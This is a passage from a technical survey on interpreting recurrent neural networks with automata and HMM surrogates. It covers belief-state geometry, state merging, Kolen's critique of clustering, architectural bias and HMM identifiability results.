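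The method added little training time, at most 16% per epoch (one pass through the training data) on film reviews. Its main limitation for interpretation is that it produces a new network, so it can't explain an existing one. Post-hoc surrogates can do this, as can the discrete bottlenecks that researchers insert into trained policy networks, which a later section covers.

### Starting from a learned automaton

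An analyst can also learn an automaton first and use it to set a network's initial weights. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, did this with state-space models, which are recurrent models with a linear update. With $z_t$ for the internal vector and $u_t$ for the input,

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C z_t$$

They proved that this form can exactly reproduce any Moore machine, an automaton whose output depends only on its current state. Each state becomes a vector with one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0, and $A$ is the identity matrix, so the state stays the same unless the input changes it. Each column of $B$ corresponds to one pair of current state and input symbol, and equals the next state's vector minus the current state's vector.

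For example, let (1, 0) mean "outside a quotation" and (0, 1) mean "inside". The column for reading a quotation mark while outside is (−1, 1), and adding it to (1, 0) gives (0, 1). The column for any letter is (0, 0). The construction works because the input $u_t$ already identifies the pair of state and symbol, which the linear equation could not compute by itself.

Fishell and colleagues added a little noise to the zeros in these matrices and trained the models on a harder task. They started from automata for arbiters, which are controllers that share a resource among several clients. The harder task added a rule that no client may get more than three grants above the average. No finite automaton can follow this rule exactly, because the grant counts have no upper limit.

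Models that started from an automaton reached 90% accuracy on average 243 epochs earlier than models with random weights, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.012). On one arbiter with five clients, the models that started from an automaton were almost perfect after 300 epochs, while those with random weights reached only 60% after 950. The drawback is that $B$ needs a column for every pair of state and input, which makes it large. Some runs with five or six clients ran out of memory on a 10-gigabyte graphics card. Fishell and colleagues don't make clear whether the models with random weights received the same paired inputs, so the encoding may account for part of the gain.

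In another experiment directly relevant to surrogates, Fishell and colleagues trained a randomly initialised model on the outputs of a known automaton until it reproduced every test sequence correctly. They then clustered the model's internal vectors and compared the clusters with the automaton's true states. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.41. They conclude that gradient descent had not recovered the automaton's structure. But they clustered only the first two principal components, so the states may have been distinct in directions that PCA discarded.

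They measured the accuracy and training speed of the models that started from an automaton, but not whether the states kept their original meanings. Training can change every entry of the three matrices, so a coordinate that began as "client 2 has the resource" may no longer mean that afterwards.

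## Trying the method on networks trained on known processes

Fishell and colleagues could compare their clusters with the true states because they had chosen the automaton that produced the training data. Nobody can make this comparison for a network trained on novels or source code. Before interpreting such a network, an analyst should therefore test the whole procedure on a network trained on data from a known HMM or automaton, where mistakes are visible.

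Even then, a correct answer has to be defined carefully. Fishell and colleagues' experiment showed that matching outputs is not enough, but a poor match between clusters and true states can also be misleading. If ten clusters divide two equally common states evenly, with five clusters to each state, the adjusted Rand index is only 0.20 even though no cluster mixes the two states. The analyst should therefore merge clusters that lead to the same outputs after every continuation before comparing them with the true states.

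If an HMM produced the data, the symbols read so far often don't determine which state it is in. Even an optimal predictor can then compute only the probability of each state. A fair test therefore compares the network's hidden states with the vector of these probabilities, called the belief vector, which the analyst can compute exactly from the HMM's known transition and emission probabilities.

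### Networks that imitate an HMM

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained plain RNNs to generate sequences with the same statistics as an HMM's. At each step the network receives a vector of random Gaussian numbers instead of a symbol, and updates its hidden vector by the plain RNN rule, with ReLU in place of tanh.

An output layer turns the hidden vector into scores for three symbols, and the network emits one of the symbols at random. The emitted symbol does not go back into the network, so all the randomness in the hidden vector comes from the input noise. Torre and colleagues tried 50, 150 and 200 hidden units with 1, 10, 100 and 200 noise inputs.

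They used three kinds of HMM:

- **Chains** of two to five states, where each step either stays in the same state or moves to a neighbour. One end of the chain nearly always emits symbol 1 and the other nearly always symbol 3. The states between them mix the two in proportion to their position. Symbol 2 has a probability of 0.01 everywhere.
- **A fully connected HMM** with three states, each favouring its own symbol.
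- **A cyclic HMM** with four states in a ring. Each state favours a pair of symbols and shares one of them with its neighbour.

Torre and colleagues minimised the Sinkhorn divergence between a batch of sequences from the network and a batch from the HMM. They compared batches because both the network and the HMM are random, so comparing individual sequences would be meaningless. The divergence matches sequences across the two batches so that the total distance between matched sequences is as small as possible. A sequence can be matched partly with several others, which makes the divergence smooth enough for gradient descent.

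Torre and colleagues then compared the trained networks with the HMMs on four measures: the distance between paired sequences, how often each symbol followed each other symbol, how common each symbol was, and how often the output changed. The networks came close to the HMMs on all four. Adding noise inputs improved the match, but going beyond 150 hidden units hardly helped, so they used 150 units and 100 noise inputs for the detailed analysis. Training became less reliable as the HMMs gained states. For the larger HMMs, they used sequences of 30 or 40 steps instead of 100, and they kept only the runs that converged.

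Without input, the activity of the network imitating a two-state HMM fell to the same fixed point from every starting position. One might have expected two resting points, with noise occasionally pushing the network from one to the other. With noise, the hidden vector instead moved in one direction around a closed loop, which grew with the variance of the noise. The loop had two slow regions, one for each common symbol, with fast transitions between them.

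Torre and colleagues mapped these regions by measuring the average number of steps before the network's most probable symbol changed. The average was more than 8 in the slow regions, fewer than 2 in the transitions, and intermediate in the "kick-zones" between them, at the exit of each slow region. They also restarted the network 30 times from the same point with fresh noise. Some runs that started in a slow region left it and others stayed, but all runs that started in a transition continued to the next slow region. The noise therefore determines when the network leaves a slow region but hardly affects what happens afterwards.

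In the network trained on the two-state HMM, two groups of three "kick neurons" start the transitions, one group for each direction. While the network is in the slow region, the total input to these neurons is far below zero, so they are silent. In the kick-zone, the input is close to zero, so a small fluctuation can switch them on. The neurons in each group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 neurons, accumulate the noise and drive the kick neurons.

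Interventions supported this account. When Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons, the network stayed in its current slow region. Removing the noise that reached these neurons through the larger populations had the same effect. Doubling either the kick neurons' activity or this noise made the hidden vector overshoot the next region. Changing neurons outside these populations did not disrupt the switching.

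### Why longer chains did not add regions

The networks trained on chains of three, four and five states did not develop more slow regions, but changed the angle between the loop and the output weights, which made the output probabilities less extreme. With the fully connected HMM, the activity separated into three loops, each joining a pair of slow regions. With the cyclic HMM, it separated into two. According to Torre and colleagues, each slow region corresponds to a different output symbol. The fully connected HMM has three symbols and three states, so it can't be used to tell whether the regions correspond to symbols or states. The chains can be used for this, and their regions corresponded to symbols.

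The published probabilities help explain this. When the HMM is in one of the three middle states of the five-state chain, it leaves that state at 95% of steps. A region where the network stays for many steps would therefore represent such a state poorly.

A two-state HMM can also imitate the five-state chain very well if its states emit their favoured symbol with a probability of about 0.84 instead of 0.99 and it switches states with a probability of about 0.089 per step. With unrounded values, this HMM matches the five-state chain perfectly on three of the four measures: the symbol frequencies, the table of successive symbols and the rate of output changes. The fourth, the correlation between symbols three steps apart, differs by less than 1%. The networks' solution, with two slow regions and less extreme outputs, looks much like this smaller HMM. A close match on such measures therefore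 doesn't imply that the network has one region for each state of the HMM.

Torre and colleagues did not fit an HMM to the hidden vectors, and there appears to be no published study that did, so the following predictions are inferences. For the network trained on the two-state HMM, a Gaussian HMM with four states would probably use two for the slow regions and two for the fast paths, since the outward and return paths lie in different places. With 20 states, it would probably divide the loop into short arcs, most of which would not correspond to anything in the original HMM.

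The lengths of the stays may also differ. The network has to accumulate noise before leaving a slow region, so one-step stays, which are the most common in an HMM, should be rare in the network. A histogram of stay lengths would test this, whereas the three measures above depend only on pairs of neighbouring symbols.

### What an optimal predictor has to track

A network that reads symbols and predicts the next one has a different task. To predict as well as possible, it has to keep all the information from the past that affects the future, and for data from an HMM the belief vector contains that information. With the matrices $A_x$ from the section on probabilistic automata, the forward algorithm becomes

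$$b_t = \frac{b_{t-1} A_{x_t}}{b_{t-1} A_{x_t} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, describe a two-state HMM that shows how many values this vector can take. With both of its free probabilities set to one half, its matrices are

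$$A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The process emits a 0 only when it moves from state 2 to state 1, so the belief vector after a 0 is (1, 0). Now suppose three 1s follow.

- After the first 1, the product is (1/2, 1/2). It already sums to one, so this is the new belief vector.
- After the second 1, the product is (1/4, 1/2), with sum 3/4. The belief vector is (1/3, 2/3).
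- After the third 1, the product is (1/6, 1/2), with sum 2/3. The belief vector is (1/4, 3/4).

After $k$ ones, the belief in state 2 is $k/(k+1)$. This value rises with each 1, so a perfect predictor has to count the 1s since the last 0, even though the process has only two states.

A surrogate fitted to such a predictor would probably have states for "one 1 since the last 0", "two 1s since the last 0" and so on. The state for "just read a 0" would match state 1 of the HMM, but none would match state 2, because the belief in state 2 never reaches 1. The fit would keep improving as states were added, quickly at first and then slowly, with no sharp change at two states, the number in the HMM. About ten states would be enough in practice, since only 1.1% of 0s are followed by ten or more 1s. No study has tested these predictions by fitting an HMM to such a network.

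### Belief vectors in recurrent networks

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested whether trained networks contain belief vectors. They trained plain RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs, each with four layers of 64 units, to predict the next symbol in sequences of eight. Some sequences came from Mess3, an HMM with three states and three symbols. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.85. Its belief vectors form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

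Riechers and colleagues calculated the exact belief vector for every context of up to eight symbols. They joined the activity of all four layers into one vector and used regression to find an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from these vectors to the belief vectors. They fitted this one map to all contexts together, weighting each by its probability.

The fit was good for all three kinds of recurrent network and poor for networks with random, untrained weights. For the LSTMs, Riechers and colleagues also compared the angles between pairs of belief vectors before and after the mapping, and the angles agreed almost perfectly, with $R^2$ between 0.99 and 1.00. The fit improved as the LSTM learned, and on one process the mapping error fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 epochs. Riechers and colleagues say that Pepper reported similar results for RNNs in 2024.

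Part of this result is unsurprising on Mess3, because the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief vector. The probability that the next symbol is "a" is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state 1, and the probabilities of the other two symbols depend on the other two states in the same way. Any network that predicts Mess3 well must therefore contain the belief vector in some form, though not necessarily a linear one. The FRDN process is a stricter test because it has only two symbols but needs four numbers to describe what the past implies about the future. The next-symbol probabilities cannot determine those four numbers, yet all three kinds of recurrent network encoded them linearly.

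No HMM with finitely many states can produce FRDN or two other processes in the study, but weighted finite automata (WFAs) with three or four states can. The networks trained on these processes encoded the weights of the small WFA, and fitted those weights much better than they fitted the beliefs of an ordinary Markov model based on the last three symbols. An HMM surrogate can only approximate such a network, however many states it has.

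The evidence is limited because Riechers and colleagues trained only one network of each kind on each process and tested contexts no longer than those used in training. A linear map also shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, obtained a much worse result with LSTMs on a harder task. They generated a new five-state HMM for every sequence and supplied its probabilities at the start, so the network had to apply the forward algorithm to an HMM it had never seen. The uncertainty in the LSTM's predictions differed from the exact value by 0.41 bits on average, which was no better than the result for a network without recurrence.

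Riechers and colleagues' LSTMs tracked the changing hidden state of Mess3, so Agarwal and colleagues are too broad in concluding that LSTMs fail when beliefs have to follow a changing hidden state. The two results are compatible if an LSTM can learn the forward algorithm for one fixed HMM but has trouble learning a version that works for any HMM.

Mamba, a recurrent state-space model whose update depends on the input, was off by only 0.024 bits on the same task. The vectors in its last layer formed five clusters, each corresponding to a different most probable HMM state. Within each cluster, the vectors varied with how certain the belief was.

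### Evidence from transformers

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) was the first to report this geometry. It found the fractal pattern of Mess3 in a trained transformer's internal vectors, again using a linear map. Transformers carry no hidden vector from one step to the next, so findings about them don't automatically apply to RNNs.

The pattern can depend on which part of the network the analyst examines. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found two different fractals inside a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3-type data. The attention step adds up a separate contribution from each earlier symbol, with distant symbols counting less, and this produces a pattern that differs from the true beliefs. The correct pattern appears only after the next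 part of the layer.

A transformer may also predict well without following the update formula. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* describes a small transformer trained on a single three-state HMM. It attended mostly to a few recent symbols, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. An RNN tested only on short contexts might do something similar. Testing it on contexts much longer than those in training would help rule this out.

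### Several processes at once

In real text, several things vary partly independently, such as whether a quotation is open and how long the current line is. Shai and colleagues imitated this by running five small processes side by side, three of them Mess3, and combining their symbols into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the data showed that a token had five parts.

A network could track the five processes jointly, which would take 242 dimensions, or separately, which would take 10. After training, 11 dimensions explained 95% of the variance in the transformers. Replacing some tokens with random ones makes separate tracking slightly inaccurate. Transformers trained with this noise still collapsed to about 10 dimensions early in training, and when the noise was heavier, they later used more dimensions to recover the lost accuracy.

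The results for recurrent networks were less clear. In every plain RNN and LSTM that Shai and colleagues tested, linear maps could recover the beliefs about all five processes. In small plain RNNs, 10 dimensions again explained 95% of the variance. In larger ones, the variance was spread more smoothly over many dimensions, and LSTMs showed this spread at smaller sizes than plain RNNs did.

A single surrogate HMM that covers the three Mess3 processes needs 27 states, while three separate HMMs need only three states each. An analyst who could find the part of the hidden vector that belongs to each process could fit a small HMM to each part, though no study has tested this. Shai and colleagues found these parts in their transformers by varying one process while holding the other four fixed, which requires knowing the processes in advance.

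### Clusters as regions of belief

If hidden vectors are close to a linear image of belief vectors, then clustering them divides the space of beliefs into regions. It does not recover the HMM's states. Two contexts in Mess3 illustrate the difference:

| Context | Belief vector | Next is "a" | Next is "b" | Next is "c" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| aba | (0.86, 0.12, 0.02) | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

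State 1 is about equally probable after both contexts, so a three-state surrogate would probably put them in the same cluster. But the optimal predictions differ, because after "aba" state 2 is almost six times as probable as state 3. No hidden vector would lie exactly at a corner of the triangle. The belief in state 1 never exceeds 0.99, however many times "a" repeats.

An accurate label for this cluster would be "contexts after which state 1 is probable". "The network is in state 1" would overstate the certainty, since the HMM is in a different state 15% of the time after a single "a". A larger surrogate would divide each corner of the triangle further, and its extra states would stand for degrees of certainty or for the second most probable state. These are again inferences from the geometry, not results of fitting an HMM to such a network.

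When the process is known, the analyst can directly measure how much information about the belief the surrogate discards. One regression predicts the exact belief vector from the full hidden vector, and another predicts it from the surrogate state alone. The difference between their errors measures the loss.

### An RNN whose hidden vectors merged

Some networks develop discrete states. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied the streaming parity task, in which the network reads 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd. A two-state automaton solves this task by switching state at every 1.

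They trained an RNN with a single layer of 100 units on all sequences of up to 10 symbols. It eventually made no errors on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. During training, they repeatedly extracted an automaton by treating the hidden vector after each sequence as a state and merging states whose vectors coincided.

The automaton first grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training sequence. The states began to merge at about the time the training error reached zero. Once enough of them had merged, every transition led to an existing state and the automaton was finite. The error then dropped for sequences of all lengths at the same moment.

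Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by the continuity of the network. Suppose two hidden vectors are close together and need the same output, but only one of them produces it. Moving the other one closer brings its output closer to the correct value too, so gradient descent may pull the two together. Their simplified model of this process predicts that two vectors merge only if the training targets agree after every shared continuation and if

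$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of shared continuations in the training data, $n$ is the length of the shortest one, and $m$ is the length of the shorter of the two sequences. $G$ is the factor, below 1, by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each step, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network. Merging therefore needs enough data and small initial weights, and it is easier for longer sequences.

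The experimental results were consistent with this, as all 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors that merged had the same correct outputs after every continuation. With too little data or large initial weights, the network kept the full tree and performed at chance on sequences of 100 symbols. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results with tanh in place of ReLU and on tasks defined by random automata.

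Many pairs that could have merged did not, especially among short sequences, so the final automaton had many more than two states. A standard algorithm that combines states with identical futures reduced it to the correct two. Redundant states are a normal result of training and don't mean that the extraction failed. They may partly explain the low score in Fishell and colleagues' experiment.

### Which tasks favour discrete states

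In the parity task, the symbols read so far determine the state exactly, so only two belief vectors are possible. Mess3 has infinitely many, because each symbol only makes some states more probable than others. The number of distinct belief vectors probably best predicts whether a well-trained network will have discrete states.

An analyst can count the distinct belief states before training anything by running the forward algorithm on all strings of increasing length. For parity, the count stays at two. With each extra symbol, it grows by one for the two-state process with matrices $A_0$ and $A_1$, and it can roughly triple for Mess3.

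The merging condition suggests the same division. In the two-state process, all contexts that end in 0 have the same future, so their hidden vectors could merge into one point. Contexts with different numbers of 1s since the last 0 have different futures, so their vectors should stay apart. Applying the condition here goes beyond what van Rossem and Saxe showed, because their model assumes a single correct output for each sequence instead of a probability.

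Discrete states can approximate belief vectors well even when there are infinitely many of them. If the HMM rarely changes state and its symbols are informative, most belief vectors lie close to a corner and form separate clusters, as they did in Mamba. If several states emit similar symbols, beliefs spread out between the corners. Parallel processes make the approximation harder because they multiply the number of state combinations that a single surrogate has to cover.

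Van Rossem and Saxe warn that an automaton may be an incomplete description in more complex or continuous settings. A network trained on source code probably has both discrete and gradually changing memory. Quotation marks switch between being inside and outside a string, much like parity, while evidence about the topic or the author's style accumulates gradually. The test process should include both kinds of memory, for example by combining a switch that one symbol flips with a hidden state that the other symbols only partly reveal. If the analysis can't separate the two in this test, its results on source code will be hard to trust.

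## Ruling out states that the analysis itself created

A test on a known process shows whether an analysis can find states that exist. The analysis may still report states that don't exist, because a fit with 20 states returns 20 states whatever the hidden vectors look like. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen described two ways clustering can produce illusory states, and a year later he showed that hidden vectors form clusters even in networks that have learned nothing. Statisticians have also pointed out that different HMMs can make exactly the same predictions.

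### Nearby vectors with different futures

Kolen starts from the definition of a state in automata theory, where two states are the same if and only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. Clustering instead groups hidden vectors by distance. But two vectors can be very close and still lead to different outputs later, or be far apart and always lead to the same outputs, like the redundant states in the parity network of the previous section.

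Small differences grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so vectors that are close together often have different futures. Kolen gives the example of a network with three units and no input, which outputs A when its first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points in a ball of radius 0.01. After one step, the points were still close together, though the ball had stretched in one direction. Their outputs first differed at step seven. By step 50, the points had spread over the whole region that the network visits. If a surrogate put all 1,000 starting points in one state, their later outputs would look random.

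Smaller clusters don't solve this problem. For example, one of Kolen's simpler systems doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. If the interval is divided into three equal regions, A, B and C, half of the numbers in A stay in A and half move to B, so a fitted model would give each transition a probability of 0.5. The numbers in B and C also divide equally between two regions. With 1,000 equal regions, each region still has exactly two successors, each with probability 0.5. Halving the size of the regions makes the system predictable for only one more step.

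Kolen set the three-unit network's weights by hand instead of training them, so the example doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way. There is some evidence that clusters in trained networks can also break down. In *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth found that networks trained on automata formed clusters for the automaton's states, but these became unstable on longer test strings. An analyst who records hidden vectors only on short passages could miss this.

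### Descriptions that depend on the measurement

Kolen's other argument concerns a dot on a spinning wheel. At regular intervals, an observer writes "r" if the dot is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. A wheel that turns once every ten readings produces "rrrrrlllll" repeatedly. Other speeds give longer or shorter runs, but the numbers of "r" and "l" within each turn differ by at most one.

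The turns of wheels at all possible speeds together form a context-free language. A finite automaton cannot recognise this language because it would need to count an unlimited number of "r" symbols. An automaton with a stack can recognise it by adding an item for each "r" and removing one for each "l".

Now suppose the observer divides the circle into three regions and writes "r", "c" or "l". Each turn then produces three runs of nearly equal length. A single stack is no longer enough, because checking the "c" symbols uses up the count that the automaton needs for the "l" symbols. The language is now in the more complex context-sensitive class, although the wheels have not changed. Kolen concludes that the "researcher's bias" determines whether a dynamical system is equivalent to a finite automaton.

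The example is less of a problem for a single network, because the change of class requires a collection of wheels with no limit on how slowly they turn. One wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of turn with two regions and seven with three, and a finite automaton can recognise either set. But the example shows that the description depends on the observer's choice of regions, so an analyst needs to try more than one.

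Kolen accepts using extraction to design an automaton when the network no longer matters, as in the work of Ginn and colleagues. Kolen's objection applies to analysts who want to explain the network.

### Clusters before any training

Networks usually start training with small random weights. These weights already organise the hidden vectors by the most recent inputs, an effect called architectural bias. To see why, write $f_x$ for the update that the network applies when it reads symbol $x$. With small weights, every update is a contraction, which means that it brings any two hidden vectors closer together by at least a fixed factor $C < 1$:

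$$\lVert f_x(h) - f_x(h') \rVert \le C\, \lVert h - h' \rVert$$

Suppose two histories end in the same $m$ symbols, and their hidden vectors were at most a distance $D$ apart before those symbols. After the first shared symbol, the vectors are at most $CD$ apart, after the second at most $C^2D$, and after the last at most $C^mD$. With $C = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, they end at most $D/32$ apart, however different the earlier symbols were.

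Different recent symbols keep vectors apart because each symbol moves them towards a different place. A network with one coordinate shows both effects. Suppose its inputs are 0 and 1, and its update is $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + 0.5x_t$, starting between 0 and 1. The result lies between 0 and 0.5 if the latest input is 0, and between 0.5 and 1 if it is 1. The input before that determines which half of this range the result falls in. Every history that ends in 10110 gives a value between 0.406 and 0.438, while every history that ends in 10111 gives one between 0.906 and 0.938. On random inputs, k-means with four clusters would divide the histories by their last two symbols. Although the network has learned nothing, the clusters and their transitions would look like a four-state machine.

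Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, demonstrated the effect on the Reber grammar, the small finite-state machine that Cleeremans and colleagues had used to train their network in 1989. Kolen gave a network with two hidden units random weights and ran it, untrained, on all the grammar's strings of up to eight symbols. The hidden vectors clustered by the last two input symbols, which determine the machine's state in this grammar, so the clusters also matched the states. Cleeremans and colleagues had attributed such clusters to training, but Kolen calls them "a property independent of its training" and suggests that much of the change from training is in how the output layer uses them.

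Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how well clusters of an RNN's hidden vectors predict the next symbol, before and after training the network. They ran the network over a training sequence, grouped its hidden vectors with k-means, and counted which symbols followed each cluster. On test data, they found the cluster nearest each hidden vector and predicted the next symbol from that cluster's counts. They used plain RNNs with 16 hidden units and up to 300 clusters, and averaged the results over ten runs.

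Their first sequence came from changes in the brightness of a chaotic laser, reduced to four symbols. A model can predict it fairly well from recent symbols. The second consisted of nested strings such as 122443, where each 1 needs a matching 3 and each 2 a matching 4, as with two kinds of brackets. Predicting the second half of such a string can require remembering all of the first half. For comparison, they also fitted variable-length Markov models, which predict from the last few symbols and look further back only where this helps. The table gives predictive log-likelihoods in nats, converted from their base-4 scores.

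| Model | Laser | Nested strings |
|---|---|---|
| every symbol equally likely | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| variable-length Markov model | −0.28 | −0.86 |
| clusters of the untrained network | −0.24 | −0.94 |
| clusters of the trained network | −0.19 | −0.71 |
| the trained network's own output | −0.19 | −0.72 |
| best possible | – | −0.66 |

On the laser data, the untrained network's clusters achieved 97% of the trained clusters' improvement over guessing. An analyst who looked only at the trained network might have credited training with nearly all of its clusters' success at prediction. On the nested strings, the untrained clusters achieved 65% of the improvement and did worse than the Markov model. Training helped here because the task requires memory that an untrained network lacks.

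The contraction in these networks was fairly strong. The slope of their activation function never exceeds 1/4, and their weights started between −0.5 and 0.5. A 16-by-16 matrix of such weights typically stretches a vector by a factor of at most about 2.3, so one update shrinks the distance between two vectors to at most about 0.58 of its previous value, and five updates shrink it to at most about 1/16. An untrained LSTM should behave similarly if its forget gates start near one half, because its memory vector then loses about half of its old content at each step.

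Architectural bias matters for the 2016 colourings because most of the states Krakovna described were recognisable from the latest character. An untrained network might well have produced similar states for spaces and punctuation. But the bias cannot explain every state. Parity depends on every 1 in the string, so two histories with the same last five symbols can have opposite parities. An untrained, contracting network would give these histories similar hidden vectors, so separate clusters for odd and even must come from training. The same is true of a state that records whether a quotation opened 200 characters ago.

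Contraction can also be useful. Ginn and colleagues found that extraction was more reliable when they penalised the spectral norm of the recurrent weights, the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. But if the penalty turned every update into a contraction, the network could not retain any information indefinitely, so too strong a penalty would favour states that record only recent symbols.

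### Different models with the same predictions

Even if the hidden vectors did come from an HMM, the data might not determine which one. A model is identifiable if no other choice of parameters gives the same distribution over observations. HMMs are never identifiable in the strictest sense, because renumbering the states leaves that distribution unchanged. A 20-state model therefore has 20! equivalent versions, about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, call this renumbering "label swapping" and treat it as harmless for most purposes.

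Splitting a state is more serious. Take the two-state HMM from the first section, where "a" has probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2. Replace state 1 with two states, 1A and 1B, and divide every probability of entering state 1 equally between them:

| | to 1A | to 1B | to 2 | Probability of "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 1A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| from 1B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
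| from 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.3 |

The initial distribution becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The probability that the first symbol is "a" is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, as before. After one "a", the probability of another is 0.655, also as before. The two models assign the same probability to every string, so no amount of text could show which is correct.

The labels "always a" for 1A and "mixed" for 1B would describe the fitted model correctly, but they depend on its probabilities of 1.0 and 0.6. Infinitely many other pairs with an average of 0.8, such as 0.9 and 0.7, would give the same predictions. The distinction also fails Kolen's definition of a state, because 1A and 1B have equal transition rows and therefore the same future. When two states in a fitted surrogate have nearly equal transition rows, the analyst should merge them and check whether the held-out score falls.

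Mathematicians have worked out when such ambiguities cannot occur. Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, proved that the distribution of three consecutive observations determines all the parameters, apart from the names of the states, under these conditions:

- The number of states is known.
- The transition matrix has full rank, so no row is a weighted sum of the others.
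- The emission distributions are linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others.

The split model breaks the second condition because two of its rows are equal. It also breaks the third, because with only two symbols at most two emission distributions can be linearly independent. Different Gaussians are always linearly independent, so a surrogate fitted to hidden vectors with Gaussian emissions meets the third condition if each state has a different Gaussian. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) gives a version of the result that covers Gaussian emissions. It again requires a known number of states and a full-rank transition matrix, and every state must have a positive initial probability.

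Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister (2014), in *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models*, showed that the emission distributions only need to differ from one another for the observations to identify the model, including its number of states. This result requires that the transition matrix has full rank and the chain is ergodic (it can reach every state from every other and has no fixed cycle). For 20 states, however, their proof uses the joint distribution of 14,843 consecutive observations, which nobody could estimate from data.

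Models that only just satisfy the conditions need very large amounts of data. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, studied this for two states. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two probabilities of switching state. Let $\delta$ be a lower limit on both, $\epsilon$ a lower limit on $|1-p-q|$, and $\zeta$ a lower limit on the distance between the emission distributions. The parameters are learnable only if the number of observations is large compared with

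$$\frac{1}{\delta^2 \epsilon^4 \zeta^6}$$

For the two-state HMM, with $\delta = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.7$ and $\zeta = 0.71$, this is about 3,300, up to an unknown constant. Halving the distance between the emission distributions multiplies it by 64, and halving $\delta$ multiplies it by 4. Surrogate states that are similar or that the network rarely enters are therefore the least reliable. Abraham and colleagues argue that expectation-maximisation performs poorly near these limits mainly because the data contain too little information. If so, running it from more starting points won't help.

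All these theorems assume that an HMM generated the observations. The network's hidden vectors come from a deterministic update instead, so fitting an HMM to them only gives the one that describes them best. Even if that HMM is unique, its states may not exist in the network.

### When the states have to be there

The strongest reply to Kolen is the theorem mentioned in the first section, which Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*. If an RNN performs a finite automaton's computation robustly, meaning that it still works when small amounts of noise disturb its hidden vector, then it must have a separate region of hidden space for each state of the smallest automaton that performs the same computation. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*,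 repaired the proof of a related result, that RNNs with such noise can perform only finite-state computations.

The textbook section *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* states the theorem more precisely, with regions that are closed, do not overlap and have non-empty interiors. Each region can consist of all the hidden vectors from which the network gives the same outputs as the automaton does from the corresponding state. Casey's regions satisfy Kolen's definition because they depend on future outputs rather than on distance. But a region need not be a tight cluster, so k-means can still miss it or split it.

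The theorem also applies only if the network robustly imitates an automaton, and many networks that classify their training strings correctly do not. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, tested this with small networks trained on example strings for the seven Tomita languages. They divided the hidden vectors into those the network accepts and those it rejects, then repeatedly split these groups according to which group the next symbol leads to. They did this with two grids approximating the hidden space, one finer than the other. As the grid becomes finer, the number of states should settle if the network imitates a finite automaton and keep growing if it doesn't.

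| Tomita language | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | Smallest correct automaton | After more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 | still growing |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 | still growing |
| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 | 4 states on both grids |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 | – |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 | 3 states on both grids |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 | still growing |

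All seven networks had learned their training strings by the first measurement, but only two appeared to be finite-state. Two more became so later, and the other three still had not after 10,000 passes through the data. The network for language 4 changed between one pass and the next. Its weights moved by only 0.004, but the automaton extracted on the finer grid shrank from 2,564 states to the correct four. Two networks with almost the same weights can therefore yield very different automata.

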